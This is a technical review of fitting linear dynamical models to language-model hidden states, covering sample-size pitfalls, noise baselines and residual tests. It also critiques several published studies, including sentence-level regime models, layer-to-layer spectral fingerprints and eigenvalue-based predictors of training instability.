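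Individual eigenvectors can be unstable even when the dynamics are real, because modes with similar eigenvalues mix easily. Comparing the subspaces that groups of modes span is then better. If U and V are orthonormal bases for two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, their overlap is ‖UᵀV‖²/k (using the Frobenius norm), which is 1 for identical subspaces and k/d on average for random ones. The k/d baseline is too low when the states occupy few of the d dimensions. For example, two random ten-dimensional subspaces of the same 100-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.1, compared with about 0.002 in the full 4,096 dimensions. Running the comparison on shuffled data gives a fairer baseline.

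Halving the data can also push an unpenalised fit to the point where its error peaks, as when 8,192 transitions at width 4,096 are split into halves of 4,096. Fits to the two halves may then differ on a mode that the full dataset estimates fairly well.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) used far more data per dimension, with about 250,000 states for transformers of width 768, to find the rotation that best carries one layer's states to the next. The rotation kept 98–99% of its accuracy across disjoint inputs. Although Oskin did not fit the rotation to directions that represent concepts, it predicted how they move between layers with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming no movement.

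If modes fitted separately to two halves of the data agree, their agreement rules out sampling error, but both fits share any bias from the penalty, from centring short trajectories or from content specific to one step.

Plotting the eigenvalues for an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data shows how they change with the amount of data. When n exceeds d, the disc of noise eigenvalues shrinks as n grows, while a real mode settles at a fixed value. For single noise trajectories shorter than d, the typical false eigenvalue instead moves towards the unit circle as the trajectory lengthens, with its modulus rising from about 0.92 at 50 steps to 0.99 at 500.

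A real mode stands out only if its eigenvalue lies outside the noise disc. If the residuals have about the same variance as the states, an eigenvalue of 0.2 lies outside the disc only when the fit uses more than 26d transitions, where d is the width, or about 106,000 at width 4,096. With fewer transitions, failing to see the mode is little evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Planting a known matrix

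To test the fitting procedure, the researcher keeps the recorded current states X, chooses a matrix A₀ whose modes are known, and generates artificial next states as A₀X plus noise. The researcher then runs the usual procedure on these data and compares the fitted modes with those of A₀.

Suppose A₀ rotates the state in one plane, shrinks it by 5% per step, and sends every component outside that plane to zero. The states are independent, with variance 1 in every direction. With 2,048 transitions at width 4,096, the minimum-norm fit keeps about half of each row, so noise aside, the planted modulus of 0.95 comes out near 0.48. The halving time falls from 13.5 steps to about one. The noise disc has a radius of 1 at this sample size, so even a modulus of 0.95 would not distinguish the mode from false ones. With 40,960 transitions, the fitted modulus stays near 0.95, well outside the noise disc,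 which then has a radius of 0.33.

A natural choice for A₀ is the fitted matrix itself, with noise drawn from its residuals on held-out transitions. The in-sample residuals are all zero when n is at most d, so using them would make the artificial data equal the real data, and the procedure would recover A₀ perfectly however inaccurate A₀ is. When n is greater than d, the in-sample residuals still understate the noise.

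Another useful test is to simulate data from the fitted matrix with the mode of interest removed, then refit. If the mode reappears in a large share of simulations, the fitting procedure can create it from the remaining dynamics and noise.

Oskin inserted a fixed rotation between two layers of the network, and the method for measuring rotation recovered it with an R² of 1.00. Over the last few layers of the unmodified network, the best rotation explained only 0.38 of the change. The test with the inserted rotation makes that low score much more convincing, because it shows that the method can detect a rotation.

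### Residuals for individual eigenpairs

Residual dynamic mode decomposition scores each eigenvalue and eigenvector by how closely the data follow them. Let w be a left eigenvector of A, so that w\*A = λw\*, where \* is the conjugate transpose. The fitted model multiplies the number w\*x by λ at every step. The residual measures how far the data depart from this:

‖w\*Y − λw\*X‖ / ‖w\*X‖.

A residual of zero means that the data follow the eigenpair exactly, and users discard eigenpairs whose residuals exceed a chosen threshold. Colbrook (2024) explains in *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that the method targets false eigenvalues that arise from approximating the Koopman operator with a finite matrix.

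The filter stops working when n is at most d. If the current states are linearly independent, the unpenalised fit satisfies AX = Y exactly, and so

w\*Y = w\*AX = λw\*X.

The numerator is zero for every eigenpair, real or false. Colbrook proves the corresponding result for DMD without truncation. Even a very strict threshold would therefore pass all the false oscillations from a noise trajectory. Just above d, the residuals are nonzero but still far too small, for the same reason that in-sample R² is too high.

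Computing the residuals on new transitions fixes this. If the states are pure noise with equal variance in every direction, w\*x and its successor are unrelated, and the expected residual is about √(1 + |λ|²). This is at least 1 for every mode, whereas the in-sample residual was 0. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) used this kind of split for a simulated fluid flow, with 500 snapshots in the first set and 1,000 in the second, which began about 40 cycles of the flow later. For activations, the new transitions should come from new prompts. The calculation needs only the sums XXᵀ, YXᵀ and YYᵀ over the new data.

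In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) apply the filter to transformer layers with a threshold of 0.1, but they compute the residuals on the data used for the fit. For LLaMA-2 7B, whose width is 4,096, they use at most 2,048 token states. At most 512 of these can be distinct, because they come from no more than eight distinct prompts of up to 64 tokens, repeated to make 32. The residuals need not vanish at the default rank of 32, but in an unrestricted fit to the same states, every nonzero mode would pass.

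Colbrook offers the dual residual as an alternative test that needs no second dataset, though testing on new transitions is safer. Each mode is a weighted sum of the current states. Applying the same weights to the next states should give λ times the mode, and the dual residual is the length of the difference divided by the length of the mode. It is not automatically zero with fewer than d transitions, but noise can still give a small value. In a noise trajectory much shorter than d, the states have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so the two weighted sums have about the same length. By Pythagoras, the dual residual is then about √(1 − |λ|²). At width 4,096, this is 0.39 for a typical false mode with 50 steps but only about 0.09 with 1,000 steps.

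A fixed threshold can also reject real modes when noise drives the system. If w\*x has a stable variance and shrinks by a factor of λ per step, noise must replace the lost variance, so even the true eigenpair has a residual of √(1 − |λ|²). At λ = 0.9 that is 0.44, and a threshold of 0.1 would reject every mode with a modulus below 0.995. For token-level fits, comparing each held-out residual with √(1 − |λ|²) makes more sense than using a fixed threshold.

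### Exact derivatives

A recurrent network's update is a known function, so software can compute its Jacobian at any state without a regression. For a plain network with hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Vuₜ + b), the Jacobian is

diag(1 − hₜ²) W,

where the square applies to each coordinate. A single state determines all d² entries. Smith and colleagues build a switching linear model from such derivatives. They train the recurrent network together with a second function that picks out its fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged, and the model's matrices come from first-order expansions of the network. This avoids estimating a separate full matrix for each regime, though the joint training means that it does not simply describe a network someone has already trained. They tested it on two synthetic tasks.

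The Jacobian of a step between transformer layers describes how one token's next state responds to changes in its current state when the other tokens' states are held fixed. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples each. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians were complex, which they interpret as rotation at every depth. But about 98.8% of the eigenvalues of a random real matrix of width 4,096 are also complex, so even results from exact Jacobians need to be compared with a random baseline.

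Their comparison with an untrained copy of OLMo is more informative. They measured the overlap between each Jacobian's leading input and output directions, which is 1 for a symmetric matrix. In the middle layers, this overlap fell from 0.95 before training to 0.65 after. The product of all the layers' Jacobians had about 326 effective dimensions before training and about 42 after. Because both copies have the same architecture, training must have caused these differences.

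They also removed the part of Llama's Jacobians that makes the eigenvectors non-perpendicular, leaving every eigenvalue unchanged. This raised the effective dimensions of the Jacobians' product from 7.1 to 45.4. A fit could therefore get every eigenvalue right and still be badly wrong about how a disturbance travels through the layers.

A researcher can check one fitted mode without computing the full Jacobian J. If the fitted matrix has a right eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, the researcher can compute Jv by automatic differentiation and compare it with λv at a few hundred states. Each comparison takes one derivative calculation for a real mode and two for a complex one, instead of the thousands needed to compute J.

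Token-to-token fits have no such reference. In a standard transformer, a token's state after layer 10 depends on earlier tokens' states after layer 9, but not on their states after layer 10. For a fixed text, the derivative of one token's state with respect to the previous token's state at the same layer is therefore exactly zero. When the model generates the text, the earlier state can affect the later one through the choice of the next token, which is discrete and often random. A nonzero token-level matrix reflects this indirect effect as well as shared context and the order of the text. Sentence-level fits at the final layer have the same problem.

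Derivatives across tokens do exist between different layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how one token's state at an intermediate layer affects later tokens at the final layer, with the text held fixed. This causal effect through the stored context differs from the transition that a token-level fit describes.

### Why a good fit can differ from the Jacobian

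A fitted matrix can differ from the Jacobian even when the fit is correct. Suppose a network computes x³ and its inputs are always −1 or 1. The outputs equal the inputs, so the best linear map has slope 1, while the derivative at both inputs is 3. The fit correctly predicts how the output differs between the two inputs, and the derivative describes the effect of a small change to either input.

Stein's lemma says that the best linear predictor of a smooth function equals its average derivative when the inputs are Gaussian. Oskin tested this on transformer layers by comparing the best linear predictor of what a layer adds to its input with the layer's average Jacobian. The cosine similarity was 0.44 on real states and 0.98 on Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance. Much of the mismatch on real states therefore comes from the shape of their distribution, which more data would not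 change. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that a well-estimated linear fit can be a poor proxy for the local Jacobian.

Even in a perfectly linear network, context can make the fitted matrix differ from the Jacobian. Suppose the next state is Bz + Cm, where z is the token's current state and m summarises the other tokens. If m tends to equal Dz, the regression gives B + CD, because it includes the effect of the context that usually accompanies z. The Jacobian with the context held fixed is B. The regression is the right choice for forecasting ordinary runs, but predicting the effect of changing z alone requires B.

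Averaging can also misrepresent the individual Jacobians. For example, rotations by 90 and −90 degrees both preserve length, but their average is the zero matrix. Ostrow and colleagues show for four open-weight language models that the singular values of an average Jacobian can be far from those of the individual ones. Anyone who uses the average Jacobian as a reference should therefore report how much the individual Jacobians vary.

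Recent evidence on that variation is mixed. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* compares 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, using a score that is 1 when their strongest output directions coincide. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. This supports using one matrix per layer for the strongest directions, at least outside the middle layers. However, the score ignores the weaker directions, which make up most of a full-width matrix.

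Using a single matrix for the whole depth would also require the layers to be similar. *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that leading directions are aligned across depth. However, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the main directions one layer writes to and the main directions the next layer reads from match little better than chance.

The most direct check is to change the state and see whether the linear model correctly predicts the effect. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, reduced the local dynamics of GPT-2 models to 32 dimensions, with separate matrices for each prompt and layer. They used these matrices to predict how much a small push at each layer would shift a concept score at the output, then made the pushes in the full network. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured rankings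 of the layers had correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 on every task shown. In the smallest GPT-2, the average was about 0.77. The tests cover one output score per task and use prompt-specific matrices, so they do not validate a single matrix fitted to many prompts. But the same experiment can test any fitted layer mode by pushing the state along v and measuring whether the change one layer later is close to λv.

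## Published fits to language-model activations, checked against their sample sizes

Researchers who fit linear dynamics to language models have mostly avoided the full-width problem by fitting small matrices to projected or learned coordinates, so most of them have enough transitions for the matrix they estimate. The problems are usually in the comparisons they draw from these fits, such as between a projected model and a full-width one, or between a large network and a small one.

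### Fits from sentence to sentence

Carson and Reisizadeh argue that a model's written reasoning moves between a few regimes, each with its own linear dynamics in a low-dimensional space. They collected about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight models, which gave roughly 40,000 sentence transitions. A single ridge regression with λ = 1 reached an R² of 0.51. Its errors formed several clusters, which they took as evidence of distinct regimes. A switching model with four regimes in 40 principal components reached 0.68 on held-out trajectories. They then removed one part of the model at a time and scored each variant on a held-out test set, where the full model scored 0.74, but they don't explain why this differs from 0.68.

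| Variant | R² | Drift coefficients at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 | 6,560 |
| Four regimes, full width | 0.60 | 67.1 million |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 | 1,640 |
| One matrix, full width | 0.51 | 16.8 million |
| Four regimes, constant offsets only | 0.35 | 160 |

They attribute the drop from 0.74 to 0.60 to overfitting or excess noise at full width. The sample size makes this plausible. Suppose all 40,000 transitions came from one model of width 4,096, and the full-width matrices could predict no more than the 40-component ones. By the formula for excess error, the score for a single matrix would then fall from 0.58 to about 0.53, and the score for four matrices with 10,000 transitions each would fall from 0.74 to about 0.56. The reported scores, 0.51 and 0.60, are close to these.

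But the transitions came from eight models, whose widths range from 2,048 (Gemma-2B) to 8,192 (Llama-2-70B). Vectors of different lengths cannot share a matrix unless they are first aligned, and Carson and Reisizadeh do not describe how they did this. If they fitted each model separately, each fit had about 5,000 transitions on average. At width 4,096, that is just above the number at which error peaks, and a lightly penalised matrix would score about −1.3 instead of 0.51. At width 8,192, the formulas in their appendix require inverting a matrix that has no inverse, so the full-width variant would have needed some regularisation that they do not report.

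The full-width model's lower score could also have a cause other than overfitting. The paper scores predictions of the projected states in its transfer experiments, but does not specify which coordinates it used in the ablation. The projected model may have been scored on its 40 components, which hold about half the variance, and the full-width model on all coordinates. In that case, a full-width model that scored 0.74 on that half and 0.46 on the rest would get the reported 0.60 overall, while predicting the 40 components as well as the projected model. Scoring both models on the same 40 components, and then on all coordinates, would settle the question.

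They also report a negative log-likelihood of 78 with projection and 210 without. These numbers are comparable only if they are computed over the same coordinates. A Gaussian with unit variances has an average negative log-likelihood of about 57 in 40 dimensions and about 5,800 in 4,096 dimensions.

The regime labels may also leak information about the state being predicted. A forecast may use only the states up to the current one, and Carson and Reisizadeh define their regime probabilities that way. However, they say they compute these probabilities with the forward-backward algorithm, which normally uses the whole trajectory, including the state to be predicted. Such a leak can produce a high score even on pure noise. Suppose the data are one-dimensional Gaussian noise and each of two regimes predicts a constant. If the label reveals whether the next value is above or below the mean, predicting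 the average of that half explains 64% of the variance. Part of the gain from 0.58 to 0.74 could come from such a leak.

The paper reports no identity baseline, but the variant in the last row of the table, which predicts the current state plus one of four offsets, scores 0.35. If the offsets help at all, the identity baseline scores below 0.35 on the same coordinates. For states with a stable variance, an identity score of 0.35 implies an average correlation of 0.675 between consecutive states, and multiplying every centred state by 0.675 would then score 0.46. A single scalar could therefore come close to the full matrix's 0.51, though the gap would be larger if the identity baseline is well below 0.35.

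Even a genuine held-out score of 0.51 could arise without any dynamics within a trace. Differences between the traces' means would be enough to produce it if they accounted for 71% of the variance. With only about four transitions per trace, these differences are hard to distinguish from slow change within a trace. Comparing the fit with the average of the trace's earlier sentences would help.

Carson and Reisizadeh also dropped transitions with jumps of 10 or less in normalised units, to remove minor variations. This filtering makes the identity baseline look worse, because it excludes the cases where the state changes little. It also selects data by the outcome, so the scores apply only to sentences that move the state a lot.

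It is also unclear which variance the projection captures, and how much. The paper's main text says that 40 components hold half the variance of the states, while the appendix says this about the increments. The appendix also reports that the length of what remains after the projection is 0.50 of the total. If half the variance remained, that ratio would be 0.71. A ratio of 0.50 would mean that the components hold 75% of the variance.

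In the transfer experiments, the switching model trained on Llama-2-70B's traces from solving maths problems scored 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on the same model answering strategy questions and 0.48 on Mistral-7B solving maths problems. The first two scores are good evidence that the fit generalises across tasks. The third is harder to interpret, because the principal components of two models have no natural correspondence and even their signs are arbitrary. A matrix close to a multiple of the identity would still transfer, since it acts the same way in every set of coordinates. Shuffling the order of the components before the transfer would test whether anything more specific carried over.

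Their second dataset is much larger relative to the size of the fitted model. They recorded about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences each, using prompts designed to get Llama-2-70B or Gemma-7B to accept misinformation. This gives around 75,000 transitions per language model to fit three regimes in 40 components, which here hold 87% of the variance. The switching model scored about 0.7, while a single linear model scored 0.33 to 0.35 in their table but about 0.45 in their text. Random estimation error should be negligible at this sample size. However, the traces cover only twelve misinformation themes, and the researchers do not say whether they kept whole themes out of the training data.

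Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fit a similar switching model, with a ridge penalty of 0.0001, but use a learned embedding instead of principal components. Their encoder learns to place neighbouring sentences of a trace close together and distant or unrelated sentences far apart. They compare base models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning, at sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and conclude that the reasoning models have more distinct patterns of switching between regimes and, in most comparisons, use more regimes.

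By their formula, a model with five regimes has 560 parameters in eight dimensions and about 126 million in 4,096. The embedding therefore eliminates nearly all of the switching model's parameters, although the encoder's weights must also be learned from data.

Their best control is the within-trajectory shuffle that the previous section recommends, applied to the embedded states. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on grade-school maths problems, shuffling reduced the average stay in a regime from 7.98 sentences to 3.04 and changed the R² advantage over a single linear model from +0.061 to −0.349. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences, unlike a static clustering of the states.

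The same control also shows that some of the persistence does not depend on order. If a trace visited five regimes at random and equally often, the average stay would be 1.25 sentences. After shuffling, the average was 3.04, which suggests that individual traces favour particular regimes throughout, so some of the measured persistence comes from differences between traces. In another control, Harrasse and colleagues trained the encoder on random pairs of non-adjacent sentences instead of neighbours, and reasoning models still had more persistent regimes in all 12 comparisons. However, both sentences in each pair came from the same trace, so the encoder could still learn to recognise the trace.

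The gain from switching in the correct order is also fairly small, between 0.035 and 0.116 in R² in the tabulated settings for the two maths datasets. The negative scores after shuffling are surprising because a switching model can reproduce a single-matrix model by using the same matrix in every regime, so it should not do much worse on its own training data. The negative scores suggest that R² was computed on new data or with a regime label that lags behind the transition, either of which would make the positive gains more credible.

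They also randomly reassigned the fitted matrices to the regimes and found that predictions got worse. This would happen even if the data were noise, because the fitting algorithm assigns each transition to a regime that predicts it well, so changing the assignments afterwards will almost certainly increase the error. Fits that transfer between datasets are better evidence. With an encoder trained only on grade-school maths, dynamics fitted to one dataset outperformed a linear baseline on another for pairs among three of the four datasets.

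They report that the regime-switching probabilities are also similar across these datasets, with scores of at least 0.85 out of 1. That is a low threshold. Suppose two four-regime systems both stay in their current regime 80% of the time, but whenever they leave a given regime, one system always moves to one regime and the other system always moves to a different one. They would score 0.80 with the regimes' original labels, and the best relabelling could only raise that score.

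Sample size may explain part of the difference in the number of regimes. Harrasse and colleagues chose that number with BIC, which can justify more parameters when there are more observations, and reasoning models usually write longer chains, with more sentences per question. Using equal numbers of sentences in each fit would remove this difference in sample size. The reasoning models still stayed in each regime longer when Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of regimes at five and kept only problems that both versions solved, so this persistence does not depend on choosing the number with BIC.

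As a causal test, they pushed a base model's activations towards the transitions of its reasoning version. The steered model solved between 22% and 60% of the problems that the base model had failed in eight attempts, again with eight attempts at each. They take the unsteered success rate as zero because the base model had already failed these problems. But a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. Without new unsteered attempts, the size of the steering effect is unknown.

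### Fits from layer to layer

Kayal and Dashti fit one matrix across all of a language model's layers for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They aim to describe how the model processes each subject using the space spanned by the matrix's main modes, which they call a spectral fingerprint. Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 36 layers and width 2,048. With 100 prompts per subject, each fit has 3,600 transitions. They restrict the matrix to rank 100, so the reduced matrix has 10,000 entries instead of 4.2 million.

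The truncation matters because an unrestricted fit of this size would have a training R² of 0.57 on pure noise, as in the earlier example, while a fit along 100 fixed directions would have only about 0.03. Unrestricted fits would overfit even more in four of the seven models, which have fewer transitions than dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 3,200 transitions per subject at width 4,096.

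Their central claim is that the map from layer to layer is nearly linear, with an R² of about 0.99 in the interior layers. R² is lower at the ends, at −0.04, 0.35 and 0.48 for the first three transitions and 0.73 for the last, so the average over all layers is 0.91. By these figures, the first three transitions account for about two thirds of the total squared relative error.

The fit explains only about 40% of the layer-to-layer change, based on the earlier comparison with the identity baseline. This figure is approximate because it comes from squaring an average error, which gives less weight to the badly predicted early layers than averaging the squared errors would. Reporting the identity baseline separately for each layer would show how much of the 0.99 the matrix contributes.

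Kayal and Dashti report no prediction error on held-out prompts. This matters because they fit a matrix of rank 100 to exactly 100 prompts per subject. The matrix's predictions all lie in a 100-dimensional space, which must hold at least 99% of the squared length of the interior states for the fit to reach 0.99. If each prompt's state kept roughly the same direction from layer to layer, the matrix could give every prompt its own direction and reproduce it. The fit would then look excellent on these prompts but could lose much of the content of a new one. Fitting on 80 prompts and predicting the other 20 would test for this with little extra computation.

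They also do not say which token's state they use or whether they average over tokens. The choice matters because the last token of a prompt often has the same role, and sometimes the same text, in every question.

They offer a failed nonlinear alternative as evidence that a linear matrix is sufficient. They tried ten configurations of a kernel method, which fits linear dynamics to nonlinear features of the states, and got errors from 0.64 to 11.83. All ten did worse than predicting no change, which had an error of 0.245, so these versions were poor models of the layers and are weak evidence about whether a better nonlinear model would help.

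The fingerprints themselves have stronger support, because they were tested on separate prompts. Kayal and Dashti divided each subject's prompts in half, computed a fingerprint from each half, and looked for the closest match among all 57 subjects. The match was the correct subject 97% of the time, against about 2% by chance, and accuracy was at least 93% in all seven models. A subject's nearest neighbour also belonged to the same broad category in 72% of cases, against 24% by chance.

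Fingerprints can be reproducible without describing dynamics. Questions on the same subject share vocabulary, so their hidden states may occupy a characteristic space regardless of layer order. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare their fingerprints with each subject's average state or principal components.

One of their results suggests that such a baseline would do well. They varied the number of modes in the fingerprint from 1 to 100, and the category score was 0.72 both with all 100 and with the 50 they chose. With all 100, the eigendecomposition no longer affects the result, because any 100 independent combinations of the same 100 vectors span the same space. That space is the image of the leading principal directions one layer later, and should be close to the space spanned by the principal components of the states themselves. Selecting 50 modes by their dynamics therefore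 did not measurably improve the score over using the whole space.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report a linearity score of 0.99, which has been cited as independent support for near-linearity. The score is the in-sample R² of an unpenalised full-width regression between adjacent layers.

The score therefore equals 1 automatically when there are no more tokens than dimensions and the token states are linearly independent. When the tokens only slightly outnumber the dimensions, the score is still far too high. The table shows this for a score of 0.99, using the formulas for independent samples.

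| Tokens per dimension | Score for pure noise | Held-out R² implied by a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 1.00 | No information |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.990 |

With ten or more tokens per dimension, a score of 0.99 is a sound measurement of linear predictability, but it still mostly reflects the residual connection. It does not strongly corroborate the fit by Kayal and Dashti, because copying the residual stream raises both scores and the older fit allows a different matrix for each pair of layers.

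People also use these fits to replace layers. Kayal and Dashti describe work by Aswani and Jabari (2026) that applies DMD along the depth of vision transformers to test whether a low-rank linear map can replace several blocks. For this purpose, the network's accuracy on new images after the replacement is a more useful score than R², because it reflects any errors in small but important directions.

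Kim and colleagues fit a separate matrix for each layer and test whether its eigenvalues can predict training failure. Before training starts, they record hidden states, fit the matrices and compute the share of eigenvalues with modulus between 0.90 and 1.05. They argue that when many eigenvalues are near 1, the network barely damps disturbances, so training at high learning rates can become unstable. This share separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best gradient-based score was 0.758.

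But the absence of normalisation layers alone predicts failure almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.989. In the tabulated runs, 81 of the 84 networks without these layers failed, while none of the 130 with them did. The eigenvalues may still help explain why normalisation helps, but a convincing test would have to show that they predict which runs fail among networks of the same type. The results for DeepNorm, one of the stable types, also complicate the interpretation, because every eigenvalue had a modulus above 1.05 and no run failed.

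Kim and colleagues' theory of the accuracy of their fits assumes that a matrix is invertible, for example because there are at least as many samples as dimensions. They describe about 2,048 samples as reliable for widths from 256 to 768. With that many samples, an unrestricted fit has an excess prediction error of 14% of the noise at width 256 and 60% at width 768. They also trained networks of width 1,024, where the excess error reaches 100% of the noise.

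The eigenvalues are more sensitive than the predictions. If a layer copies its input and adds an unpredictable part with a tenth of the variance of the states, all the true eigenvalues are 1. With 2,048 samples, an unrestricted fit would put about 70% of the eigenvalues between 0.90 and 1.05 at width 256, but only about 40% at width 768. Wider networks would therefore appear to have a smaller share of eigenvalues near 1 even if their layers worked the same way.

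By default, they restrict the matrix to rank 32, which greatly reduces this noise. However, they first whiten the data, rescaling it so that the current states have nearly equal variance in every direction. This makes the choice of the 32 directions with the largest variance close to arbitrary. Projecting before whitening would avoid the problem.

Their fits to trained language models use much less data, at most the 512 distinct states mentioned earlier. That is at most 0.67 distinct states per dimension for the smallest GPT-2, which has width 768, and at most 0.125 for LLaMA-2 7B. Kim and colleagues report that larger models have fewer eigenvalues near 1 and larger linear-fit errors. This trend could come from the sampling, since the number of distinct states per dimension falls as the models grow. Using the same number of distinct states per dimension in every model would separate the effect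 of model size from the effect of sampling.

They also find that the linear fit gets worse with depth. In LLaMA-2, the error relative to the size of the layer's update rises from 0.45 in early layers to 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted fit to so few distinct states would have zero error in every layer, so these values must come from a restricted fit. Comparing layers is more reliable than comparing models, because every layer has the same width and the same tokens, but the choice of 32 directions could still affect the result.

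Kim and colleagues added a training penalty that moves the estimated eigenvalues away from values they consider risky. It reduced failures from 16 of 24 runs to 3, while generic penalties that used similar amounts of computation left 11 to 13. This is good evidence that the penalty helps networks without normalisation. The penalty can help even if the estimated eigenvalues are inaccurate, so these results do not show that the estimates match the network's true eigenvalues.

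### Fits to the tokens of a single response

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, use fitted dynamics to keep a language model exploring during reinforcement learning, which often makes a model settle too early on one way of solving problems. They argue that this rigidity shows up in the hidden states, and that more varied eigenvalues indicate more flexible computation.

For each response, the method passes the final-layer state at every token through a learned dictionary, which turns it into m numbers between 0 and 1. It then fits an m-by-m matrix by least squares and computes the variance of the moduli of the matrix's eigenvalues. Training encourages higher values of this variance, called the dynamic spectral dispersion, especially for responses that earn an above-average reward.

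The accuracy of that matrix depends on the number of tokens relative to m, and so does the dispersion, even when there are no dynamics. Suppose the m numbers are pure noise. If a response has m/2 transitions, half of the eigenvalues are zero and most of the others lie near the unit circle, as for the long noise trajectories described earlier, so the dispersion is close to 0.25. If it has 10m transitions, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 0.33 and the dispersion is about 0.006. Two responses can therefore have very different dispersions just because their lengths differ.

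Zhang and colleagues' training curves show that, under the standard method, both the dispersion and the randomness of the model's word choices fell quickly in the first 50 steps. They interpret the fall as a loss of flexibility. Their plots show that response length also changes during training, so a fairer comparison would compute the dispersion on segments with the same number of tokens. Randomly reordering the tokens within each segment would then show how much dispersion remains without any dynamics.

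The dictionary is trained to minimise the error of the fitted eigenvectors. But if a response has no more than m transitions and the states are linearly independent, a matrix fitted to that response has zero error whatever the dictionary, so the response contributes nothing to training. The matrix also tends to have an eigenvalue near 1 that reflects only the average of the dictionary's outputs, because those outputs are all positive and the least-squares formula has no intercept.

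The trained models still improved. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over six maths benchmarks was 43.5 with the paper's method, compared with 39.2 for the best earlier method with a full set of scores and 34.8 for standard training. A penalty on the hidden states can be useful even if the quantity it is based on is a poor measure of flexibility. Training with an equally strong penalty on the spread of the hidden states, ignoring their order, would test whether the dynamics matter.

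### The studies side by side

Widths in the table come from the models' published specifications where the studies themselves do not give them.

| Study | Width and data | What they fit | Comparison | Test on new data | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and Reisizadeh | 2,048 to 8,192; about 40,000 transitions over eight models | Ridge with λ = 1; four regimes in 40 components | Simpler versions of the model, no identity baseline | Held-out trajectories, with the scoring space unstated for the ablation | Sentence states are partly predictable; the cause of the full-width model's lower score is unclear |
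| Harrasse and colleagues | 1,536 to 5,120; sentences from 500 to 7,473 problems per dataset | Switching model in a learned embedding | Single linear model, shuffled sentences | Transfer between datasets | Regimes depend on sentence order; their number may depend on the amount of text |
| Kayal and Dashti | 2,048 in the main model; 3,600 transitions per subject | One rank-100 matrix for all layers | Identity, on five subjects | Fingerprints from separate prompts, but no prediction error | Subjects have stable fingerprints, which may not need dynamics |
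| Kim and colleagues, new networks | 128 to 1,024; 2,048 samples by default | One matrix per layer, rank 32 by default | Gradient measures and other penalties | Whether training later failed | The training penalty works; the eigenvalues add little to knowing the type of normalisation |
| Kim and colleagues, trained models | 768 to 4,096; at most 512 distinct states | One matrix per layer, rank 32 by default | Other layers and model sizes | None for the fitted matrices | Differences between model sizes could come from sampling |
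| Zhang and colleagues | 2,048 and 3,584 in the main text-only models; one response per fit | An m-by-m matrix on learned features | Other training methods | Benchmark accuracy after training | The training method works; the dispersion also depends on response length |
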